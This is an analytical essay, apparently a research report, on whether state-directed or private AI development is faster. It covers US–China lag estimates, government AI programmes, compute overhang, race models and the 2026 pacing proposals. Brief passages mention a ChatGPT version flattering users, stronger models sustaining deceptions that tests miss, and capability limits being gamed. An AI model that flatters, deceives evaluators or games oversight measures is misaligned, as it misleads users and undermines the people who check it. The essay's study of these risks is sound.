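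Rapley (2025) describes a system in which provincial governments, competing to meet growth targets, steer resources to local firms and then leave them to compete fiercely. He compares this with China's car industry, in which more than 100 manufacturers compete. If he is right, China has made more use of competition than a single national project would, and its record is evidence about subsidised competition rather than central control.

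### How many months behind

CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, gives the most detailed estimate. In April 2026 it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and several American models on nine sets of tasks in cybersecurity, software engineering, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It then borrowed a method from school examinations. Each model has an ability score θ and each task a difficulty δ, and

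chance that the model solves the task = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI finds the scores that best fit all the results and scales them so that 200 extra points triple the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 scored 800, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 999 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that DeepSeek V4 solves half the time, Opus 4.6 would succeed about 75 per cent of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93 per cent. DeepSeek V4 performed much like GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier, so CAISI put the lag at eight months.

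DeepSeek's own test results imply a lag of only about two months. CAISI's figure is more trustworthy, even though CAISI is an American agency judging a Chinese company, because it chose its tests before seeing any results and two of them used tasks that developers could not have trained on. DeepSeek chose which scores to publish. The size of the gap depends heavily on the test. DeepSeek V4 solved 97 per cent of the problems in one mathematics test, against 100 per cent for GPT-5.5, but scored 44 per cent against 78 in a private test of rewriting software in another programming language.

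For the same reason, percentage gaps are a poor measure of how far apart models are in time. Caixin Global (2026) reports that the Stanford AI Index, an annual survey of the field, found a gap of only 2.7 per cent between the best American and Chinese models. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from another state-run newspaper, gives about 3 per cent, the lowest on record. When most good models score near the top of a test, a small difference in score can represent many months of progress.

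The gap in months also depends on how it is calculated from the scores, and *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, a blog post by scaling01, describes three methods. Suppose a Chinese model scores 150 in July, and the best American model scored 148 the previous December and 152 in March. Matching the Chinese model with the stronger American one gives a gap of four months, and matching it with the weaker one gives seven. A smooth line through the American scores passes 150 in mid-January, which gives five and a half months. scaling01 prefers the smooth line, which does seem the least sensitive to when companies release models.

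Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones on its capabilities index by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. Every model at the frontier in that period was American. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download, are mostly Chinese. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) puts the average lag of open-weight models behind closed ones at four months from January to May 2026, or eight points on the index. Eight points would take about seven months at the frontier's average pace of 14 points a year, so the four-month figure suggests that the frontier has recently been moving faster than that.

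Sources disagree most about Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it beat the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI at building web pages, in a ranking by the evaluator Arena. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, wrote that K3 had overturned the usual estimate that Chinese models trail American ones by six to eight months. Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* puts the new gap at a couple of weeks. But UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint test by the British and American government institutes, found K3 well below the latest frontier models in cybersecurity. K3 had probably caught up in some popular uses but not in harder ones.

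| Estimate | Period | Models compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 and the US frontier | About 8 months |
| DeepSeek's own results | April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 and the US frontier | About 2 months |
| Epoch AI | Since 2023 | Best Chinese and best US models | 7 months on average, from 4 to 14 |
| Edwards and Emberson | January to May 2026 | Best open-weight and best closed models | 4 months on average |
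| Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce | July 2026 | Kimi K3 and the US frontier | A couple of weeks |

Later news is mixed. The House committees reported that a new Zhipu model could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier. In late November, however, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* (Ahmed, 2026) warned that the lag could grow to nine months. Most careful estimates fall between four and nine months. They all compare released models, so they miss any lead that American companies have in unreleased ones.

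### What else could explain the gap

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of its best AI chips to China, although it has since loosened the rules. If a Chinese developer can use a fifth as much compute as an American leader, that alone would put it a year behind, because frontier training compute is growing fivefold a year. The measured lag is shorter, which would mean Chinese companies make up some of the difference with better methods or by learning from others. DW, the German broadcaster, reports that the chip restrictions pushed Chinese firms towards cheaper open models that were good enough for most uses.

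Chinese developers also have much less private capital than American ones. American private investment in AI was $285.9 billion, according to Caixin Global, and since January 2025 the United States has barred its investors from backing Chinese AI and chip companies. Fortune (2026) reports that China is now barring foreign investment in them too. Chinese developers' sales are also smaller. Moonshot's annual recurring revenue was around $300 million in June 2026, according to NDTV, less than 1 per cent of Anthropic's run-rate revenue a month earlier. A Chinese company therefore gets much less from the revenue feedback loop, whatever its government does.

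Other differences make China look faster than it would be alone. American researchers published many of the methods that Chinese companies use, and the companies can also train on the answers of better models, which is called distillation. The House committees say that federal investigators found major Chinese developers using fraudulent accounts and proxy networks to collect American models' answers on a large scale. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may also explain why K3 did well in some areas and badly in cybersecurity. Distillation can shorten a follower's lag but cannot easily get it ahead, because it requires a better model to copy. How fast China catches up is therefore poor evidence of how fast it would advance if it were in the lead.

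China's late start is a weaker explanation. Moonshot and DeepSeek were founded in 2023, after ChatGPT, but the government's AI plan was more than five years old by then, and Wu Dao 2.0 had come out 17 months before ChatGPT. The state had the ambition and some of the researchers, but an American company released the product that set off the boom.

It is also unclear whether Beijing shares American companies' goal of building AGI. Chan testified that Chinese policymakers aim to spread AI as a general-purpose technology, not to build AGI. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) similarly explains that China's term "general AI" refers to uses such as raising factory productivity, not to matching human thought. The same commission had urged Congress in 2024 to race China to AGI. However, governments can hide their intentions, and Liang has repeatedly told investors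 that DeepSeek is pursuing AGI. The Chinese state now holds voting shares in DeepSeek, although its published plans do not call for building AGI.

Having less compute and money makes China's system look slower at developing AI than it is, while copying makes it look faster. The gap does not measure how much state direction speeds or slows development, because these effects do not cancel out neatly and especially because private companies built the leading models on both sides.

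### The Genesis Mission

The American government's largest AI programme, the Genesis Mission, also leaves frontier models to companies. The Department of Energy leads the mission, which aims to use AI to double the productivity of American science within a decade, according to *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026). The department runs the national laboratories, which have large supercomputers and decades of experimental data.

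The US government's Genesis Mission, which aims to boost science with AI, has a $5 billion budget to which several agencies contribute (Washenko, 2026, *US outlines its $5 billion Genesis Mission to boost science with AI*). The four largest American cloud and internet companies would spend that much in about two and a half days at the rate they planned for 2026. By October the mission had 297 projects, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards* (2026).

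*Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that Nvidia, AMD, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others committed $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits to the mission. That is almost half the mission's budget, though the credits probably cost the companies less than their stated value. The government is therefore mainly a user of frontier AI that companies have built. The mission might speed up science, and its projects might eventually lead to better chips or materials, but it does little to bring forward the next frontier model. Critics also fear that it takes money from other research. Darío Gil, the mission's head, disputes reports that his office has diverted funds.

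The US government has bought more direct influence elsewhere, taking a stake of about 10 per cent in Intel, the struggling chipmaker, in August 2025. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Anthropic earned about that much in a single day in the third quarter of 2026, so the contracts gave the Pentagon little financial influence over the laboratories.

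### Abu Dhabi's Falcon models

Abu Dhabi, a small and wealthy state, has tried building models itself. Its government funds the Technology Innovation Institute, which released Falcon 40B in May 2023. The model went to the top of a widely used ranking of open models, and Falcon 180B followed in September. The institute trained Falcon 180B on up to 4,096 Nvidia chips rented from Amazon, using about 7 million chip-hours. At $2 to $4 per chip-hour, that would have cost $14 million to $28 million. OpenAI spent several times more on GPT-4.

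The Falcon models show that a government institute can get fairly close to the frontier quickly when the methods are public and it can rent the chips. Falcon 180B came out six months after GPT-4 and was clearly weaker, but among the best open models of its day. Staying close was harder, and within about a year models from Meta, Alibaba and others had overtaken it and the institute had turned mainly to smaller models that run on modest hardware.

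Abu Dhabi has since put far more effort into foreign laboratories. MGX, a state-backed investment company it founded in 2024, has bought stakes in OpenAI and xAI. The emirate is also building a large data-centre campus with OpenAI and other American companies. For a country with capital and energy but few AI researchers, this was probably the faster way to get access to frontier AI. These investments also mean that some of what counts as private investment in American AI comes from a state.

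### When governments slow the laboratories down

Governments can also delay private development, sometimes without meaning to. A dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic began when the company refused to remove restrictions on using its models for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. Anthropic said AI was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons. In March 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a national security supply chain risk under two laws and ordered military contractors to stop doing business with it. President Trump banned its products across the government.

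In August a federal judge in San Francisco, Rita Lin, struck down one designation, the contractor order, and the government-wide ban, finding that the administration had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that in September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted Hegseth's concern that an overly constrained model might shut down during a military operation.

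Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business, but its revenue still grew 47 per cent between the second and third quarters, or about 14 per cent a month. If it lost $2 billion of sales in the third quarter, that would be slightly less than a month's growth. The dispute therefore probably slowed Anthropic by weeks at most, and customers who left may have bought from a rival. A government that went on to use its emergency powers against a laboratory could do much more damage.

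Chinese regulators halted the share sale of Alibaba's affiliate Ant Group in November 2020, and in 2021 they fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan for abusing its market position. Rapley sees such actions as a way to stop owners from becoming too powerful and to keep markets competitive, which might help progress in the long run. These actions also made private investors wary of Chinese technology companies just before AI began to need far more capital.

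Industrial policy can also slow AI development. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that officials had encouraged DeepSeek, China's best-known AI laboratory, to use chips from Huawei, the country's leading chip designer. DeepSeek had persistent technical problems when it tried to train its next model on them, so it returned to Nvidia chips for training and delayed the model. The policy may still prove worthwhile if it gives China a good supply of its own chips.

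### What governments chose instead

The American and Chinese governments could each afford to run a large AI laboratory, but neither has made one the centre of its AI policy. They have spent mostly on inputs such as chips and electricity, or on ways to use AI.

| Programme or company | Money | Main use |
|---|---|---|
| China's Big Fund, since 2014 | 687 billion yuan (about $100 billion) | Chip factories and their suppliers |
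| China's national AI fund, since 2025 | 60 billion yuan (about $9 billion) | Shares in AI companies |
| Genesis Mission | $5 billion | AI for science |
| DeepSeek's two funding rounds, 2026 | About $22 billion | Frontier models, chips and staff |
| Four largest US cloud and internet companies, 2026 | $720 billion to $740 billion | Data centres, chips and other assets |

The Big Fund's total since 2014 equals about seven weeks of the American companies' planned spending. DeepSeek alone has raised more than twice the size of the national AI fund. These comparisons understate the Chinese state's contribution because they leave out local subsidies, cheap loans from state banks and spending by state-owned telecoms companies. Bank of America estimated in 2025 that China would invest 600 billion to 700 billion yuan in AI that year, of which the government would supply about 400 billion. Even the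 whole sum, less than $100 billion, was under a quarter of what Nordvig's estimate implies the United States spent on AI data centres.

One explanation for these choices is that officials think companies do the work better. Researchers left the Chinese government's own institute for start-ups, which the government then helped to finance. Another is that neither government has wanted transformative AI badly enough to pay for it directly. Both governments' published aims fit that explanation, since a country can pursue wide use in industry and faster science with models a few months behind the best.

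The choice could still change. The Next Web argued that if China cannot buy enough of Nvidia's best chips, its state funds have a reason to back the laboratories that do well without them. The national AI fund's voting shares in DeepSeek are a small step towards this. It would be a much better test of how fast state direction can go if a state owned a controlling share in a laboratory, set AGI as the goal and supplied the chips, but no state has yet done all three.

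## What a difference in speed means for alignment work

Most estimates put the gap in speed between private and state-directed AI development at months, and few put it above two years. Pooling the American laboratories' compute today might save nine to eleven months, while Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that a national project would have a lead of about two years. How much a delay of that size would help alignment researchers depends on how fast AI is changing when the delay comes and on whether anyone uses the extra months for safety work.

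### How much AI changes in a year

METR, in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, measures progress by the length of the software tasks that AI can complete. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the length of task, in hours of a human expert's time, at which METR expects the model to succeed half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found in November that this horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. The best public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers. In March 2025 the horizon was about an hour. For a gap of *t* months,

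difference in task length = 2^(t / 3.6)

| Gap | Example | Doublings | Difference in task length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | Average lag of Chinese models since 2023 | 1.9 | About 4-fold |
| 10 months | Delay after a developer freezes its spending | 2.8 | About 7-fold |
| 1 year | | 3.3 | About 10-fold |
| 2 years | Epoch AI's estimate for a national project | 6.7 | About 100-fold |

If another economic system were a year behind today's, its best public models would manage tasks of under three hours instead of 27.

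This conversion is only illustrative, though the doubling time looks fairly solid. In a LessWrong post, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version, so a year's growth would be between about 8-fold and 13-fold. The horizons themselves were less stable, rising by 28 to 47 per cent when failed human attempts were counted. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, which ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check.

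A tenfold gain in time horizon also represents more progress at some points on the scale than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people between two and 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours.

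Performance on test tasks is also a poor guide to performance at work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared time horizons estimated from METR's trend with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own use of AI. At an 80 per cent success rate, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. A 33-fold gap would amount to about a year and a half of progress if the internal horizons also grew tenfold a year, but Naam finds that OpenAI's grew much more slowly between June and October.

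The models also do worse on work that needs judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked the models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the results useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Much alignment research is more like these tasks than like coding, so AI may speed up the development of more capable models well before it speeds up the work of making them safe.

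The pace could also change. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, when horizons were already growing about tenfold a year, predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, but none had appeared by November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes Benjamin Todd's extrapolation that AI will do nearly all of Anthropic's research by the end of 2027. Horizons would then probably grow much more than tenfold in a year. If a slower system grew at METR's earlier estimated rate, doubling every seven months, a tenfold increase would take almost two years, and researchers would have twice as long with each generation of models.

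### What alignment researchers need

Some alignment work is easy to divide. A hundred researchers can each look for a different kind of bad behaviour in a model at the same time, so researcher-years (people multiplied by the years they work) are a fair measure of how much they can do.

Other work has to happen in order. A team that wants to know whether a training method makes a model honest has to train the model, test it, and find out why it failed before designing the next attempt. If each round takes four months, the team can complete three in a year, whether the field has 100 people or 10,000.

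Researchers also need models that resemble the dangerous ones. A weak model cannot sustain a deception for weeks, so a test that catches all of its lies might miss those of a stronger model.

The value of an extra year therefore depends on when it comes. Suppose the alignment field grows steadily from 100 to 2,000 people over the ten years before transformative AI. Suppose also that it grows because AI is improving, so a pause in AI would also stop the field from growing.

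| When the extra year comes | Researcher-years gained | Rounds of experiments gained | Models available to study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten years before | 100 | 3 | Too weak to show most of the dangerous behaviour |
| Two years before | About 1,100 | 3 | Task horizons about 100 times shorter, at today's pace |
| Just before | 2,000 | 3 | Almost the same as the dangerous ones |
| Spread evenly over the ten years | About 630 | 3 | Each generation for about 10 per cent longer |

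On these assumptions, the last year provides 20 times as many researcher-years as the earliest, and its models are far more useful. If private investment brought deep learning forward by a few years in the 2010s, alignment research may have lost less than the number of years suggests. But early years matter more if the field needs time to grow. Universities need several years to train a researcher, for example, and legislatures are slow to write laws. Early work can also start a long chain of experiments that a large team could not fit into the final year.

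In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Nick Bostrom also thinks time for safety research is worth more late in AI development than early. Before AGI exists, researchers can study only its weaker predecessors, and they make moderate progress. Once they have the real system, they can test it in confinement and use it to help with the research. Bostrom expects progress to be very rapid for weeks or months, fast for about a year, back to roughly its earlier rate for several years, and finally very slow because researchers will have solved the easier problems.

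This is plausible, but METR's finding about judgment gives reason to doubt that the system would help as much as Bostrom hopes. Perhaps nobody will know which year is the last, either. A developer that plans to slow down just before the dangerous model has to recognise that model in time, when its rivals are probably close behind. A delay two years before that model is less valuable, but it does not require such exact timing.

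### The compute-overhang argument

Some people argue that going slowly now would make AI more dangerous later by creating a compute overhang, a stock of unused computing power that would let AI advance suddenly once someone used it. In *Planning for AGI and Beyond* (2023), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, argued that developing AGI sooner would probably make the transition slower, because less unused compute would have built up. Bostrom lists a similar danger among the ways a pause could backfire. Chips and algorithms would keep improving during the pause, and AI would then advance explosively before the world had a chance to get used to weaker systems.

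AI has already had one small overhang. A computer roughly able to train AlexNet existed 15 years before anyone did so, and image recognition improved abruptly when a team in Toronto trained the model. The sudden improvement wasn't dangerous because AlexNet could only classify photographs.

The growth rates from the first section give a rough idea of how large a new overhang might be. Suppose developers stop training larger models for two years, while each year chips get 1.49 times better per dollar and algorithms get three times better. When they start again, the same budget buys about 20 times as much effective compute. At the normal rate of nearly 16-fold a year, a 20-fold increase would take about 13 months, so the jump would cancel 13 of the 24 months and leave a net delay of 11.

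There would therefore be both a delay and a jump. Alignment researchers would have the full two years before the jump, but they would be working with older models and would then face a much larger step from one model to the next. Whether that is a good tradeoff depends on whether methods that work on the old models still work after the jump.

The calculation also assumes that chips would improve just as fast even if nobody trained larger models. AI companies are now the main buyers of the most advanced chips, and a system that spent less on AI would give manufacturers less reason to improve them or build factories. Altman's conduct fits the overhang argument badly. In early 2024 news organisations reported that he was seeking trillions of dollars to expand chip production, which would add to the compute available for a later jump.

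Developers would struggle to use a large overhang immediately, because they would have to test their methods on smaller runs first. A government that ended a pause could also limit how much larger each new run could be than the last.

The overhang argument is therefore strongest against a complete ban that ends suddenly, and weak against an economy that develops AI more slowly, since that economy would use its chips as it built them. It applies quite well to a state that takes over late. The national training run that Epoch AI's researchers described would be about 240 times as large as the largest publicly known run of mid-2026, so a merger could create the kind of jump that people who worry about overhangs want to avoid.

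### Whether a slower system would use the time

Extra time helps only if developers spend it on safety. Lovely thinks governments are more likely than firms to do so, because a firm can leave much of the cost of a disaster to others. Suppose a company would earn $10 billion by releasing a model three months early, and the release has a one in 1,000 chance of causing $20 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $20 billion, twice the gain. But a company worth $1 trillion can lose at most that much, so its expected loss is only about $1 billion, and it releases the model. A government that counted all the damage within its borders would usually wait.

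Governments do not always take harm to the public into account, and secrecy makes it easier not to. From 1944 the American plutonium plant at Hanford released large amounts of radioactive iodine, and people living downwind did not learn of it until 1986. Grunewald cited two Soviet accidents in the 2024 forum comment that prompted Lovely's argument. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and officials blamed bad meat for more than a decade. The operators at Chernobyl did not know about a fault in the reactor's control rods, although tests at another plant had revealed it three years before the 1986 explosion.

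In these cases the harm fell mainly on people who had no say in the project. Officials took more care with dangers that threatened them or their goal. Before the first nuclear test, physicists on the Manhattan Project calculated whether the explosion could ignite the atmosphere and concluded that it could not. After a fire killed three astronauts in January 1967, NASA flew no crews for 21 months while it redesigned the spacecraft, even though it had a deadline and a Soviet rival. A misaligned AI would threaten its makers along with everyone else, so a state project would have some reason for care. But alignment researchers have no method comparable to the physicists' calculation for proving that a system is safe.

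A secret project would also keep outside researchers away from the models they most need to study. Companies sell access to theirs, which is how users discovered that one version of ChatGPT flattered them. This advantage is limited because companies also use stronger, unreleased models internally. A state that wanted the benefits of both arrangements would have to give independent researchers access to its secret project, which its security staff would probably resist.

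### When a state would choose to hurry

A government might also find that it could not afford to go slowly. Researchers at RAND, an American policy research organisation, modelled this choice for two rival countries. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, assume that one of the two will certainly build AGI. Each country decides either to develop it at a normal pace or to hurry by taking resources away from reducing risk. The winner gets *A* and the loser *B*. If just one country hurries, the other's chance of winning falls from one half to *x*, and if either hurries, both pay a cost *c* for the greater risk of disaster. When its rival is careful, a country gains by hurrying if

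(0.5 − x) × (A − B) > c

If the winner gets 100, the loser gets 20, and a careful country has a 25 per cent chance of beating one that hurries, the left side is 20. The table gives the average result for one country at two levels of shared cost.

| This country | Its rival | Result if the shared cost is 10 | Result if the shared cost is 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | Careful | 60 | 60 |
| Hurries | Careful | 70 | 50 |
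| Careful | Hurries | 30 | 10 |
| Hurries | Hurries | 50 | 30 |

When the cost is 10, each country does better by hurrying, whatever the other does, so both hurry and get 50 instead of 60. This is the prisoner's dilemma of the title. When the cost is 30, each country prefers to be careful if it expects the other to be careful, but it will hurry if it suspects that the other is hurrying. Abraham and colleagues conclude that the two countries need ways to check each other's behaviour even when both would prefer to be careful.

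In a second version, the race lasts for many rounds, and each country gains something from its AI in every round before AGI arrives. Two careful countries can then stay careful if each gains enough more from caution than from hurrying in those rounds. With the shared cost at 10, each has to gain about 1.1 more per round from caution than from hurrying if AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving in each round, and 10 more if the chance is 50 per cent. Cooperation therefore gets harder as AGI gets closer, which is when Bostrom thinks a pause would be most useful.

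In the version with many rounds, a profit-driven country also gains more from hurrying before the race ends, because companies usually earn more by releasing better models sooner. A state project that sold nothing would not have that reason to hurry, though its leaders would still fear losing the race. The 2026 model of speed and safety described earlier suggests that having many firms in one country pushes them all towards speed.

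RAND's model leaves out how much sooner AGI would arrive if a country hurried. It also assumes that both countries see the same risks and rewards, but the American and Chinese governments have published different aims for AI. If China mainly wants to spread AI through its economy, as it states in its plans, an American government that hurried for fear of losing a race to AGI might be wrong that China was racing.

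### How long it would be worth waiting

Bostrom asks how long a decision-maker should wait before launching superintelligence if the only aim is to lengthen the lives of people alive today. He assumes that people have about 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence would cure ageing and extend this to about 1,400 years. If the only options were to launch immediately or never, launching would increase life expectancy as long as the chance that it killed everyone was below about 97 per cent.

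When waiting is possible, each year of safety work reduces the risk, but about one person in 40 dies in the meantime. The delay that gives the longest average life is

delay = (1 / r) × ln[ p × (m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁) ]

where *p* is the chance of disaster if the launch happened today and *r* is the rate at which safety work reduces it. The yearly death rate is *m₀* before the launch, or 1 in 40, and *m₁* after it, or 1 in 1,400. If the formula gives a negative number, the best choice is to launch immediately. For a starting risk of 20 per cent, the results are:

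| Share of the remaining risk that safety work removes each year | Best delay |
|---|---|
| 5% | None |
| 20% | 3.2 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years |

Waiting is pointless when safety work makes almost no progress, and a short wait is enough when progress is very fast. The longest waits are best when progress is between these extremes. In the more detailed versions of Bostrom's model, the best course is usually to move quickly until AGI is possible and then pause for some months or a few years, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In some versions, it is even worth speeding up the earlier stage to reach the period of rapid safety progress sooner.

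These results depend heavily on whose lives count. The formula gives no weight to people who would be born later, and human extinction would prevent all those lives. Counting them would justify much longer waits for even a small reduction in risk. Bostrom leaves that analysis for later work. In what appears to be his own reply in the online discussion of *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, he writes that he would not defend the narrower view as the correct one. In *Full speed ahead*, Olle Häggström calls the paper an argument for AI accelerationism, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances.

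Even on Bostrom's assumptions, a fast start helps only if developers can pause near the end. He thinks the least risky pause is one in which the leading developer uses up its lead to take extra precautions, since the pause ends when a rival catches up. But he notes that current leads amount to a few months at most. A government could maintain a longer pause, but that pause would be more likely to become permanent or move AI into military hands. He suggests that if the United States and China were level, they could suspend large training runs for a limited time and let inspectors check that the biggest data centres were idle. Competition between companies may therefore provide the fast start he recommends but make the later pause harder.

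### The pacing proposals of 2026

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the American government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development.

In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that he had become convinced companies must slow the improvement of their models so that safety work could keep up. He warned that commercial incentives could spur a race to the bottom. Altman and Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX and its AI developer xAI, responded favourably.

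*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined legislation in November. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) divides it into five principles: risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators who work inside the laboratories, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and a general pacing of the frontier. The government could block risky training, and a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, but Amodei opposes a general pause.

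At METR's current rate, task horizons grow about 1.5-fold in 60 days and 1.8-fold in 90, so each wait would set a company back by less than one doubling. Three months would be too short for even one round of the four-month experiments in the earlier example. But the wait would come late, when researchers have the new model to study, and Bostrom expects research to go fastest then.

On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026), they suggested measuring ability by perplexity, or how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied in *Measuring model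 capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that this measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He argued that using it would also push companies towards reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results, and that a developer could then make a model much more dangerous without passing the limit.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes the rules to suit itself (Axios, *AI leaders beg*, December 2026). Small companies would find risk assessments and resident evaluators harder to pay for, and a rule that slowed everyone could preserve the leaders' advantage. Karpf (2026) also objects to the plan in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* He agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but notes that Anthropic is winning that competition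 and asks why the industry should police itself. Sacks's objection applies best to rules that impose the same fixed cost on every developer, and less well to a waiting period for much stronger models, because that would mainly slow the companies that had them.

Amodei's plan relies on legislation, and the employees also appealed to the government in their July letter, which suggests that neither he nor they think one company can slow down for long by itself. The companies' finances support that view, since Anthropic has to make most of its promised payments for compute even if its sales stop growing. A company can hold back a single model, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, but that slows research very little if its staff keep using the model.

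A company can allow outside checks on its own, and they would provide some of the verification that RAND's model requires. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six METR staff now have employee-like access, and that it can request narrow redactions but cannot veto their reports. If a company promised to go slowly, this kind of access could show rivals that it was keeping its promise.

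An agreement among American laboratories would also leave out Chinese ones. Suppose each American developer built two much stronger models a year, and each 90-day wait delayed its progress by the full 90 days. Each developer would lose about six months a year to a Chinese rival that did not wait, so a seven-month lead would last a little over a year. The actual loss would probably be smaller, because American staff could keep working with the older model during the wait, and Chinese developers who train on the answers of American models would have less to copy.
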